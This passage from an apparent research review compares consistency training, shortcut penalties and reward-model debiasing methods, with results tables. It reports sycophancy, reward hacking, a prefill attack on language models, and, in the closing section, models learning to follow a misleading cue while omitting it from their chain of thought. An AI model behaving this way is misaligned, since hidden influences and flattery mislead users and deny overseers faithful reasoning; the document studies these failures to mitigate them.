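The two methods did equally well on sycophancy, but they seem to change the model in different ways. Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B with each method. ACT brought the activations on the two prompts closer together, as intended, but hardly changed BCT's loss. BCT reduced its own loss while the activations moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer to both prompts while processing them more differently than before.

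ACT could be trained, but it was at best slightly better than BCT. The researchers had expected either that matching activations would be too hard to train, or that ACT would clearly beat BCT because it constrains the model's computation more directly.

A model that processes both prompts identically must answer them identically, so the idea behind the prediction is still appealing. But training only brings the activations closer, and a small remaining difference can still change the answer. The penalty also treats differences that affect the answer the same as those that don't. BCT penalises only the outcome, so the model can keep harmless internal differences.

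BCT also worked in some later experiments where penalties on the model's internals didn't. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues compared BCT with ACT and two related penalties, one on a different set of activations and one on how the model distributes its attention over the text. The clearest case was the *prefill attack*, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. The prompt is unchanged, so its activations are the same with and without the attack, and a penalty on the difference has nothing to reduce. The two new penalties barely helped, while BCT reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

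They also studied conversations in which a user repeatedly rejects Gemma 3 27B's answers and the model starts to write replies that resemble distress. BCT eliminated this pattern, but all three penalties made it slightly worse. The researchers recommend penalties on the model's internals for failures caused by a removable piece of text in the prompt, and BCT for failures that develop over the course of a reply or a conversation. Alternating between the losses or applying them one after another did no better than using a single loss.

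BCT can also generalize in unwanted ways. When Gautam and colleagues trained a model to stay calm and keep engaging after rejections, it became worse at refusing jailbreaks, where continuing to engage is the wrong response. But training only against jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy.

Both methods assume that the model's behaviour on clean prompts is worth copying. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested cases where it isn't, by applying seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that had been deliberately given bad habits. The training generally made the models less likely to exploit flaws in a reward, but it made them more sycophantic.

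Unlike ACT, BCT doesn't need access to the model's activations. But *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that BCT can teach a model to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it.

### Image classifiers with planted shortcuts

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared several penalties with corrected examples in image classification. One data set, DecoyMNIST, used the handwritten digits described earlier, with a grey corner square whose shade indicates the correct answer only in training. A harder one, DecoyFMNIST, had the same squares on pictures of clothing. A third, ISIC19, used real photographs of skin lesions, with a coloured patch beside some of the benign ones.

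Four of the methods penalized the network for relying on pixels that a person had marked as irrelevant, and each measured that reliance differently. One of them, the "right for the right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues, uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. A fifth method, HINT, rewarded the network for relying on the relevant pixels. The last, *counterexamples*, used the same marks as the penalties but did not change the loss. It added a copy of each training picture with the marked pixels replaced by random values and the label unchanged.

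Each figure is the average test accuracy over five runs:

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on slopes (Ross and colleagues) | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
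| Reward for right reasons (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

A network trained on clothing without squares scored 89.1%, so the best penalty removed essentially all of the damage, and counterexamples scored within two points of that penalty. The choice of penalty mattered far more than the choice between a penalty and counterexamples, with nearly 13 points between the best and worst penalties on clothing. HINT did no better there than plain training. It rewards a network for relying on the clothing, but the network can do that and still rely on the square.

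The comparison favours the penalties in one respect. They need a value for λ, which counterexamples don't, and Friedrich and colleagues chose it by trying values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on the test pictures, where the shortcut no longer worked. Developers seldom have such pictures for a real problem. The chosen values ranged from 1 to 1,000,000 across the penalties, so a guess could easily have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Some penalties made training collapse when λ was badly set, while the slope penalty was the least sensitive to it.

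Training with counterexamples was also faster than training with either penalty. Plain training on the clothing pictures took 95 seconds, counterexamples took 179 because they doubled the data, and the slope penalty took 489. The penalty on influence functions, which needs second derivatives, took 1,205 seconds.

### Faulty and scarce corrections

Penalties did better when the marks were incomplete. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with marks that covered only half of each square. On clothing pictures, the slope penalty still raised accuracy by 24.2 points, compared with 31.1 for complete marks. The gain from counterexamples shrank from 29.4 points to 3.4. The original pictures stayed in the training data with their squares intact, and each corrected copy still had half a square whose shade revealed the answer, so training did little to stop the network from using the shade.

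The same thing could happen with text. If an editor deletes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" from a prompt but leaves "as someone who grew up there", the edited copy still contains a hint of the user's opinion.

The researchers also marked areas unrelated to the square or the clothing. These marks shouldn't change accuracy much, and they didn't with the slope penalty or counterexamples. But accuracy fell 37.3 points with the penalty on influence functions, probably because training collapsed, and rose 12.2 points with the penalty on contextual decomposition. The contextual decomposition penalty raised accuracy by 6 points even with no marks, although that result varied widely between runs. If a method improves accuracy even when the marks are irrelevant or missing, its success with correct marks is poor evidence that it uses them.

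The slope penalty also needed only a few dozen marks from people to overcome the shortcut, while counterexamples needed considerably more. This is probably because a large λ can make a few marks count heavily, whereas a few corrected copies among 60,000 ordinary pictures barely change the average loss. A developer could repeat the corrected copies many times, but the experiment didn't include that.

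Finally, the researchers trained networks normally until they depended on the square, then switched on each method. Counterexamples and the slope penalty both corrected this, although accuracy under the slope penalty dropped sharply before it recovered.

### Did the networks stop using the square?

Accuracy alone can't show why a network is right, so Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the square each network appeared to use. They did this with three *explanation methods*, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to a prediction. Slopes are the measure inside the best penalty. Grad-CAM uses activations and gradients from a late layer of the network, and LIME changes parts of the picture and observes how the prediction responds. The table gives the share of the square that each method highlighted on clothing pictures:

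| Training | Slopes | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Penalty on slopes | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Counterexamples | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

The penalty reduced its own measure, slopes, to zero, but the other two measures still highlighted about a quarter of the square. Counterexamples did nearly as well on those two, which agrees with the small difference in accuracy. Slopes alone would have made the penalty look far superior. The same pattern appeared with the penalty on Grad-CAM maps, the other one in this table with its own measure. It reduced the Grad-CAM figure to 4.6% but left LIME's at 38.1%.

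None of these numbers directly measures what the network uses. The explanation methods often contradicted one another, and on the digits, Grad-CAM maps sometimes failed to highlight the square even in networks whose accuracy showed they depended on it.

On skin lesions, no method raised accuracy, and the researchers' measures gave conflicting results on whether anything had improved. The penalty on Grad-CAM maps cut the highlighted share of the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9% when measured by Grad-CAM, and from 63.6% to 34.7% when measured by LIME. Counterexamples changed all three measures by about two points or less. Other shortcuts in the photographs may explain why accuracy did not rise, since neither approach can correct a shortcut that nobody has marked. After the slope penalty had discouraged reliance on the patches, for example, the explanations highlighted unmarked dark corners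 in some of the pictures.

### Generated counterexamples

Friedrich and colleagues' counterexamples depended on a person knowing about the square. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement. An image generator edits a training picture until the classifier's prediction changes. A *teacher*, which can be a person or another model, then checks whether the edit changed the feature that determines the true class. If it didn't, the classifier relies on a shortcut, and the edited picture is added to the training data with its original label. The developer then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

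Suppose a classifier has to detect smiles, and most of the smiling faces in its training data carry a copyright tag. The generator may change the classifier's answer from "serious" to "smiling" just by adding a tag. The teacher sees that the face hasn't changed, so the picture becomes a new training example of a serious face with a tag, even if nobody suspected beforehand that the tag was a problem.

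The researchers compared this with RR-ClArC, a penalty on how strongly the output responds to the shortcut's direction in the network's activations, similar in spirit to the reliance penalty that Fel and colleagues used against sycophancy. Accuracy here is an average over four groups, each class with and without the shortcut, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones:

| Task | Shortcut | Original classifier | Penalty | Generated counterexamples |
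|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle in rats | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Generated counterexamples did better than the penalty on everything except the tissue samples. Bender and colleagues note that the penalty had an advantage, because they gave it perfect labels showing which pictures contained the shortcut. But their own method also had privileged information, because its teacher was a classifier trained on data from which they had removed the artificial link between shortcut and class. A developer who had such a classifier could often just use it. A separate test with a human teacher also improved the classifier, though only on the simple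 squares and with a weaker shortcut.

When the researchers replaced the teacher's judgement with random decisions, the classifier's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so extra pictures alone can't explain the improvement.

The choice of generator mattered just as much. On the tissue samples, the generator that Bender and colleagues chose raised accuracy to 78.7%. Three others left it unchanged or lowered it, with results between 48.4% and 55.3%. Some generators failed to find any useful edit, and others tended to change only small features. A generator therefore has a role like that of the proxy in a penalty, because the classifier never gets a correction for a kind of change that the generator can't produce.

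The method has one clear advantage over this penalty because the generator can create examples missing from the training data. The penalty needs smiling faces without a tag or serious faces with one, so the researchers can't apply it if every smiling face in the data has a tag and no serious face does.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) repeated the comparison with very little data and strong shortcuts, and again found generated counterexamples the most consistently effective. Both had worked on the method, so this isn't independent confirmation. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) gives some outside support for their view of penalties. It concludes that existing penalties help but don't adequately separate real causes from shortcuts.

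Other recent experiments support using corrected examples but don't compare them with a penalty. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) started with an image classifier that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions. After an update with relevant counterexamples, the patch changed about 10%, and accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The repair was incomplete, since the patch changed only 1.2% of predictions in a classifier that had never learned the shortcut.

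*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used generated X-rays to make classifiers rely less on the angle of the image, without making them worse at detecting fluid around the lungs. The researchers tested the classifiers on images from a different generator. Otherwise a classifier could have appeared to improve just by learning the quirks of the generator that produced its training data, much as the slope penalty looked perfect when judged by slopes.

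Delzer and Bender also found that both approaches have a problem when pictures without the shortcut are rare, because the validation data then contain too few of them to reliably choose the best λ or decide which retrained classifier to keep.

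## What changes when the judge of the criterion is itself a trained model?

The comparisons on images and trivia questions had an answer key, but none exists for qualities like candour or tact, so the judge is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It learns to reward whatever the chosen replies have in common, which may include length or flattery. Researchers have corrected for this by changing the reward model's loss function or its training data. Each method has outperformed an uncorrected reward model, but the main tests of each did not compare it with the other.

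### The Bradley-Terry loss

The backflip experiment turned the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one clip. Reward models for language use the same formula, called the *Bradley-Terry model*, on pairs of replies. If r_w is the score of the reply that the person chose and r_l is the score of the other, the loss on the pair is

loss = −log σ( r_w − r_l ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

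Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak poem, and a labeller prefers the candid reply to the flattering one. Early in training, the reward model scores the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 1.5. The candid reply's lead is −1, so the model predicts a 27% chance that it is preferred, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the lead, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to the lead is one minus that probability, or 0.73. When the lead reaches +1, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient's size is 0.27.

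The label doesn't record why the labeller preferred the candid reply. They may have valued its honesty, but the reply may also have been longer or better laid out, and the loss falls just as much if the reward model learns one of those features instead.

Suppose labellers prefer the longer reply in 70% of pairs. A reward model that used only length could score the longer reply in each pair higher by log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Its average loss would be 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so training favours this shortcut. More pairs of the same kind don't help, because the longer reply still wins 70% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, note that labellers may take length as a sign of thoroughness and may favour replies that flatter them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found imbalances of this kind in the training data of existing reward models.

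### A separate component for length

In an early fix for length bias, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a main scorer with 7 billion parameters alongside a small one with 560 million. They added random noise to the numbers that represent each word in the small scorer's input, which blurs the meaning of a reply but not its length, so the small scorer learns mostly about length. Each scorer produces a difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected replies, and the training loss applies to the sum of the two differences. After training, the researchers discarded the small scorer and used the main one alone as the reward.

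The method reduces how much the main scorer can lower its loss by rewarding length. If the small scorer already scores the longer reply 2 points higher, the gradient on the main scorer starts at 0.12 instead of 0.5 when the longer reply won, and at 0.88 when the shorter reply won. The main scorer therefore learns most from the pairs that length can't explain.

ODIN, a 2024 method described by Wang and colleagues, makes a similar separation inside one reward model. The model has two outputs, one for content quality and one for length, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality output. Both methods were designed to address only length.

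### The causal reward model

Wang and colleagues wanted a fix that would work for any spurious feature a developer could name. Ideally, changing only that feature wouldn't change a reply's score. Checking this directly would require pairs of replies that differ only in that feature. They considered such pairs too hard to get, since it is difficult to halve a 100-word reply without changing anything else about it. They settled for a weaker condition that can be tested on ordinary data, which is that the distribution of scores should be the same whatever the feature's value.

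To apply it to length, they sort replies into bins, from short to long, and compare the bins using *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f of ( average of f under P − average of f under Q )²

P and Q are the distributions of scores in two bins, and f is any function from a chosen family of smooth functions. The MMD is the largest squared gap, over all functions in the family, between a function's average in one bin and its average in the other. If both bins contain the same mix of scores, every function has the same average in both, so the MMD is zero. Comparing only the average scores would miss some differences, such as long replies scoring either very high or very low while short ones all score in the middle.

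With one common family of functions, for example, the MMD is 0.79 if every short reply scores 0 and every long one scores 1. The full loss adds up the MMD over pairs of bins:

loss = − average of log σ( r_w − r_l ) + λ · Σ MMD( P_m, P_m′ )

If long replies really are better on average, forcing both groups to have the same scores also discards part of the quality that the reward model should measure. The researchers therefore also tried a *conditional* version of the penalty, which compares chosen replies only with other chosen replies and rejected ones only with other rejected ones. Longer replies can still score higher overall if people chose them more often.

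The sycophancy experiment used training data with a planted stock phrase. Each prompt asked a question and suggested the correct answer, adding that the user wasn't sure. In 80% of pairs, the chosen reply began "Yes, you are right.", and in the rest the rejected reply did. Llama-3 8B, an open language model, was trained against each reward model and then generated 50 replies to every test prompt. All 50 replies contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts with the plain reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty, and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

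The improvement may be smaller than it looks. A prompt counts only if all 50 of its replies contain the phrase, so a model that used the phrase in about 97% of its replies to every prompt would also score about 20%. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but it doesn't test whether the model will contradict a user who is wrong, because the user's suggestion was correct in every prompt.

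Results on other biases were mixed. The researchers filtered restaurant and film reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a particular topic, then measured how much that topic affected the model's verdict. The conditional penalty reduced the price bias in restaurant reviews from 18.9 to 0.5 and raised accuracy. It reduced the music bias in film reviews from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy on those reviews to 88.4% but left most of the bias.

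Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, tested the causal reward model on a similar sycophancy task in which some users suggested wrong answers. They varied how often the stock phrase accompanied the better reply and recorded each reward model's worst accuracy. The causal reward model scored 54%, the plain one 47%, and random scoring 49%. Their own method scored 63%. It splits the model's internal description of a reply into two parts and trains the reward model only on the part unrelated to the phrase. The causal reward model's advantage over the plain one was much smaller than in the original experiment, though Ng and colleagues used a small, older language model and may not have tuned the causal reward model as carefully as their own method.

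### Crome

Wang and colleagues avoided writing edited replies, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. In its method, Crome, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy or clarity. It then produces two kinds of training pair, without trying to vary length or flattery.

*Causal pairs* contain an answer and a copy in which Gemini has improved or damaged one of those attributes, with as few other changes as possible. The label prefers the better version. *Neutral pairs* contain two existing answers attached to an unrelated question. Two replies about a poem, for instance, might appear under a question about tax. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie, and a reward model that scores the longer one higher incurs a loss. If Δ is the difference between the two scores,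 the loss on a tie is

−½ · [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

The loss on a neutral pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. For a small difference Δ, the loss is close to 0.69 + Δ²/8, so adding neutral pairs has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared difference in scores. Crome also gives neutral pairs their own weight, λ, which the researchers left at 1. The paper's formula for the combined loss has an extra minus sign that would reward large differences, but its explanation makes clear that the loss is meant to penalize them.

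They also discarded any new pair that an ordinary reward model judged correctly and confidently, so the remaining pairs were adversarial examples for that model.

The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences, and compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons involving replies to other questions. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two replies:

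| Base model | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Much of the gain over RRM came from safety questions, where Gemma 2 9B improved from 73.1% to 84.1%. On difficult chat questions, the same model scored 3.3 points lower with Crome than with RRM.

A reward model could in theory judge the neutral pairs correctly by treating all replies as equal whenever the question doesn't match, and still favour longer replies when it does. Tests on altered inputs suggest that training on the pairs does more than teach this shortcut. The tests covered 23 kinds of change that shouldn't affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that uses Gemma 2 9B and reads both replies together did best on 21 of them. Adding any of the tested types of neutral pair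 also gave better results than using causal pairs alone.

Some of the improvement may come from Gemini itself, since the causal pairs train a small reward model on a much stronger model's judgments of what makes a good answer. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B did the editing, the version of Crome that reads both replies scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 87.8% when Gemini did it and about 82.5% for RRM. Crome's gain over RRM was therefore roughly half as large with Gemma as the editor.

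### Have the repairs been compared on equal terms?

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome only with plain training and another data method, and Wang and colleagues compared their penalty mainly with plain reward models. Broader comparisons can be hard to run. When *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested another repair on sycophancy, most of the alternatives it considered were designed for length bias, and the code for the causal reward model wasn't public.

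Comparisons within the loss-side group are easier to find. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested ODIN, an MMD penalty and its own method, none of which is a data-side repair, on the same tasks. In one comparison, ODIN identified the better reply 66.7% of the time on data like its training data and 57.5% of the time on other data. The MMD penalty scored 67.1% and 57.9%, and the paper's own method scored 70.6% and 61.2%.

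*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to a comparison across the two groups. It uses four reward models, either to train language models from the same family or to select their replies: a plain one, ODIN, RRM, and PRISM, which uses the paper's own penalty. It reports that PRISM produced the best replies. Such results are hard to interpret when the reward models have different base models. In the paper's RewardBench figures, RRM's 84.2% comes from a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and PRISM's 87.8% from one built on Llama-3 8B. Crome's best score is also 87.8%, but its base model and training data differ from PRISM's. A fair test would keep the base model and training data fixed and change only the repair, and none of these papers does that for a penalty and a set of edited pairs.

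### Does a penalty fix only one bias at a time?

People often argue for adversarial data because added examples can correct several biases, whereas a penalty handles one named bias. The history of length penalties supports this argument, and so does the causal reward model, which Wang and colleagues trained separately for each bias, specifying the feature to ignore.

PRISM is a counterexample, because it penalises several features in a single loss. A program measures the length of each reply and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. For each batch of replies, Ye and colleagues calculate the correlation between the reward and each feature, square it, and add the total to the loss:

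penalty = Σⱼ ( correlation between reward and feature j )²

A second term requires a slightly larger score margin on pairs that are alike in these features, where the preference must depend on something else. On RM-Bench, a test with misleading differences in style, a plain reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy. With PRISM, all three correlations were close to zero.

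The benefit to accuracy was less clear. PRISM had the highest average on RM-Bench, 71.0%, but scored 46.9% on the hardest level, where another reward model of the same size reached 53.0%. A long list of penalised features is also more likely to include one that matters, and GPT-4o's ratings include helpfulness, which a reward model presumably should reward.

Repairs to the training data can also depend on naming the biases to fix. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added a chosen fault, such as jargon or vagueness, to rejected replies and trained on pairs in which the faulty version was still labelled as worse. Fine-tuning on these pairs brought reward models closer to people's preferences on all five biases tested, but someone had to choose those biases first. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits that keep a reply's meaning to find the training pairs on which the reward model is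 most easily swayed, then gives those pairs less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss.

PRISM and Crome therefore differ in whether somebody has to name the bias. PRISM needs a measure of every feature it penalises, while Crome needs a list of what makes an answer good. Crome has the advantage if people can describe quality more fully than they can list possible shortcuts, which is probably true for factual questions. For tact, people disagree about what belongs on the list, and an incomplete list can cause the same harm as the partial edits that Joshi and He studied.

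Missing a bias can be costly, because fixing one may strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. They used three penalty strengths, with four runs of each:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
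| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty didn't change multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy and length would have called it a success. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already favour confident replies.

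Length may be tied to sycophancy in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies to people who described a personal conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Replies that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although measured sycophancy didn't change significantly in their training experiment.

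They also prove that no score on a fixed set of replies can show whether a repair to a reward model removed the problem or moved it to a different feature, even if the correct reward for every reply is known. The proof changes only the language model that trains on the reward, keeping the reward model and the test set fixed. One language model improves, while another starts to exploit a different feature. High scores on RewardBench are therefore weak evidence that either Crome or PRISM is a real repair.

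Crome has some evidence from new replies. When Srivastava and colleagues used it to pick the best of 32 replies, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better than the plain reward model's on 44.8% of prompts and worse on 21.9%. But these win rates don't show whether the chosen replies were also more confident or more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, including data-side ones, and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution.

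### When the judges disagree

All of these repairs assume that one reply in each pair is better, or that the two are equally good. For a subjective criterion, people may disagree about which is better. A labeller who prefers autumn to summer isn't making a mistake, but the Bradley-Terry loss treats that choice the same way as choosing Paris over London as the capital of France.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, added a term for disagreement. They asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and calculated a margin from the votes:

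m = | votes for the first reply − 5 | / 5

The margin is 1 if the votes are unanimous, 0.2 if they split 6–4, and 0 if they split evenly. The loss then becomes

loss = −log σ( r_w − r_l − m )

Training separates the scores more when the judges agree. When one score leads the other by 1, the force widening the gap is 0.5 for a unanimous pair and 0.27 for an evenly split one.

To test this, three people looked at 150 pairs of replies from six data sets and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and the average estimate rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose question had several acceptable answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 with one correct answer. It rose more, from 0.25 to 0.38, on pairs with several acceptable answers from data sets absent from training, but there were only 34 of those. Results got worse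 on two of the six data sets. The direction is encouraging, but the test is too small to show how much the margin helps.

The margin also represents disagreement only indirectly. When a pair is evenly split, m = 0 and the loss is the ordinary one, which still favours the reply the original labeller chose rather than pulling the pair towards a tie. The formula also ignores which reply won the vote. If nine of the ten votes go against the original label, the margin is still 0.8, and training pushes harder towards the reply most of the judges rejected.

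Added labels can carry the same information without these problems. Suppose ten people judge a pair, and the developer enters it ten times, once with each person's choice. If a share p prefer the first reply and Δ is its lead, the average loss is

−p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest when Δ = log( p / (1 − p) ). At that point, the reward model's predicted probability equals the share of people who prefer the first reply:

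| Vote | Margin | Best lead with all ten labels in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 7–3 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 10–0 | 1.0 | No upper limit |

With an even split, this is exactly Crome's loss for a tie. The developer needs more labels but no new loss function. Padmakumar and colleagues call several human judgements per pair the gold standard, but they used a language model's votes because having people relabel existing data sets would cost too much. Those votes are a doubtful substitute, since ten answers from one model may vary much less than the opinions of ten people, or vary for different reasons. Padmakumar and colleagues didn't compare the margin with repeated labels.

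Repeated labels can also help separate quality from personal taste, if the developer records who gave each one. If one labeller is swayed by length and another by flattery, but both value accuracy, then accuracy is the only thing their choices have in common. Ng and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong mathematical assumptions, a developer can recover the shared features from such data without naming any bias in advance. The proof requires that every labeller responds to all the genuine qualities and that no spurious feature sways them all. Length may well break the second condition. Their experiments tested only the easier case, in which the developer already knows the spurious feature.

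### Written rubrics

A developer can also settle some disagreements before training by writing a rubric that adds a set number of points to a reply's reward for each item it meets. A rubric for feedback on a poem might give two points for naming its main weakness, two for a specific suggestion and one for a kind opening. A flattering reply with no criticism would earn one point out of five, and a candid, considerate one all five.

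People who disagree about tact can see these rubric weights and argue about them, whereas in a reward model trained on pairs the same decision is implicit in the parameters. But a trained model still judges each reply, and it may rate a long one as more "specific" than a short one. Lamparth and colleagues' proof also covers rubric scores, because it applies to any reward that ends up as a single number.

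The same list of qualities can be used in either approach. PRISM turns GPT-4o's ratings into a penalty, while Crome uses its list to direct the edits. With Crome, someone can read a sample of the edited pairs and remove the bad ones before training. A rubric used as a reward has to score new replies throughout training, including kinds that its writers didn't anticipate.

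## Can a model satisfy the training signal without meeting the criterion?

Yes, and it has happened with both approaches. Training on corrected examples has taught models to stop mentioning a misleading cue, but some of their answers still followed it. An extra reward based on users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but the users who tried it seemed pleased. Penalties on a model's internals can also spoil the tools a developer needs to check the result.

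### Following a cue without mentioning it

Many models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. Suppose a user is fairly sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that writes "the user thinks it's Sydney, so I'll go with that" is sycophantic, but anyone who reads the reasoning can see why it gave the wrong answer. The cause is much harder to spot if the model gives the same answer but writes a confident paragraph about Sydney's size and history instead.

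BCT can push a model from the first kind of reply towards the second. The model learns to repeat a reply generated from the clean prompt. That reply can't mention the cue, so training discourages mentioning the cue as well as giving the wrong answer. The model may get better at leaving the cue out of its replies than at ignoring it.

Imran and colleagues tested this on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. They used multiple-choice questions with six kinds of cue, each pointing to a wrong option:

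| Cue | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Distractor argument | Someone else's argument for the wrong option, with a request not to be biased by it |
| Suggested answer | A remark that the user leans towards the wrong option |
| Distractor fact | A trivial fact about the wrong option, described as possibly irrelevant |
| Post hoc | An earlier turn in which the model seems to have chosen the wrong option, then a request to explain its reasoning |
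| Black squares | Solved examples with a square beside each right answer, then a question with the square beside a wrong one |
| Wrong examples | Solved examples that all have wrong answers |

The researchers trained on the distractor argument alone, using fairly easy questions, and tested all six cues on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately hard benchmark. They asked each test question once with the cue and once without it, and counted how often the cue switched the answer to the suggested option. They then counted how many of the responses with switched answers mentioned the cue at all.

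After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often in these replies, both for the training cue and on average over the other five. In a control run, the researchers applied BCT to two copies of the clean prompt. The rate of mention hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop.

### Matching rates instead of replies

Imran and colleagues' alternative is *rate matching consistency training*, or RMCT. It compares how often the model chooses the suggested option on the two prompts and ignores how the model words its replies. For each question, the developer samples many replies to both prompts. If p is the share of replies that choose the suggested option when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share without the cue, each reply to the prompt with the cue earns

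reward = −(p − p₀) · (T − p)

where T is 1 if that reply chose the suggested option and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the model chooses the suggested option 40% of the time with the cue (p) and 5% of the time without it (p₀). A reply that chooses it gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets −0.35 × −0.4 = +0.14, so training lowers p. The rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. If p fell below p₀, the rewards would change sign and training would raise p.

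The formula follows from the policy-gradient identity. If p₀ stays fixed, half the squared gap between the rates, ½(p − p₀)², has the gradient (p − p₀) · ∇p. The identity turns ∇p into the average of (T − p) · ∇log π over the sampled replies, with p as the baseline. RMCT therefore applies a custom loss to the same kind of prompt pairs that BCT uses as training data.

The two methods compared as follows:

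| Measure | BCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on the training cue | Fell on both models | Fell on both models, but by less |
| Switches on the other five cues, Llama | Fell | Fell by about as much |
| Switches on the other five cues, GPT-OSS | No clear change | Fell |
| Mentions of the training cue | Fell on both models | Fell on GPT-OSS only |
| Mentions of the other five cues | Fell on both models | No clear change on Llama, rose on GPT-OSS |

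BCT failed to generalise on GPT-OSS mainly because the model became more likely to follow the post hoc cue, the only cue that involved an earlier turn in the conversation. The researchers also used each method to train on two cues at once, with wrong examples as the added cue. BCT again substantially reduced how often the model mentioned the cues, and RMCT reduced it much less.

GPT-OSS's mentions of its training cue fell, which shows that RMCT doesn't fully protect such mentions. If nearly every sampled reply that mentions a cue also follows it, a reward that discourages following the cue also discourages mentioning it. The researchers recommend defining T by the final answer and never by the reasoning, but caution that even this is not a guarantee.

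Chance could also have distorted the measurements. Without a cue, the untrained models got only 11% to 13% of these questions right, so they must often have been guessing, and a guess can match the suggested option by chance. If training removes the switches that the cue caused, these chance matches make up more of the switches that remain, and replies are less likely to mention a cue that didn't cause the switch. This could explain part of the drop in mentions of the cue after BCT, but it can't easily explain all of it, because RMCT reduced switches on the other five cues at least as much and the models didn't mention those cues any less.

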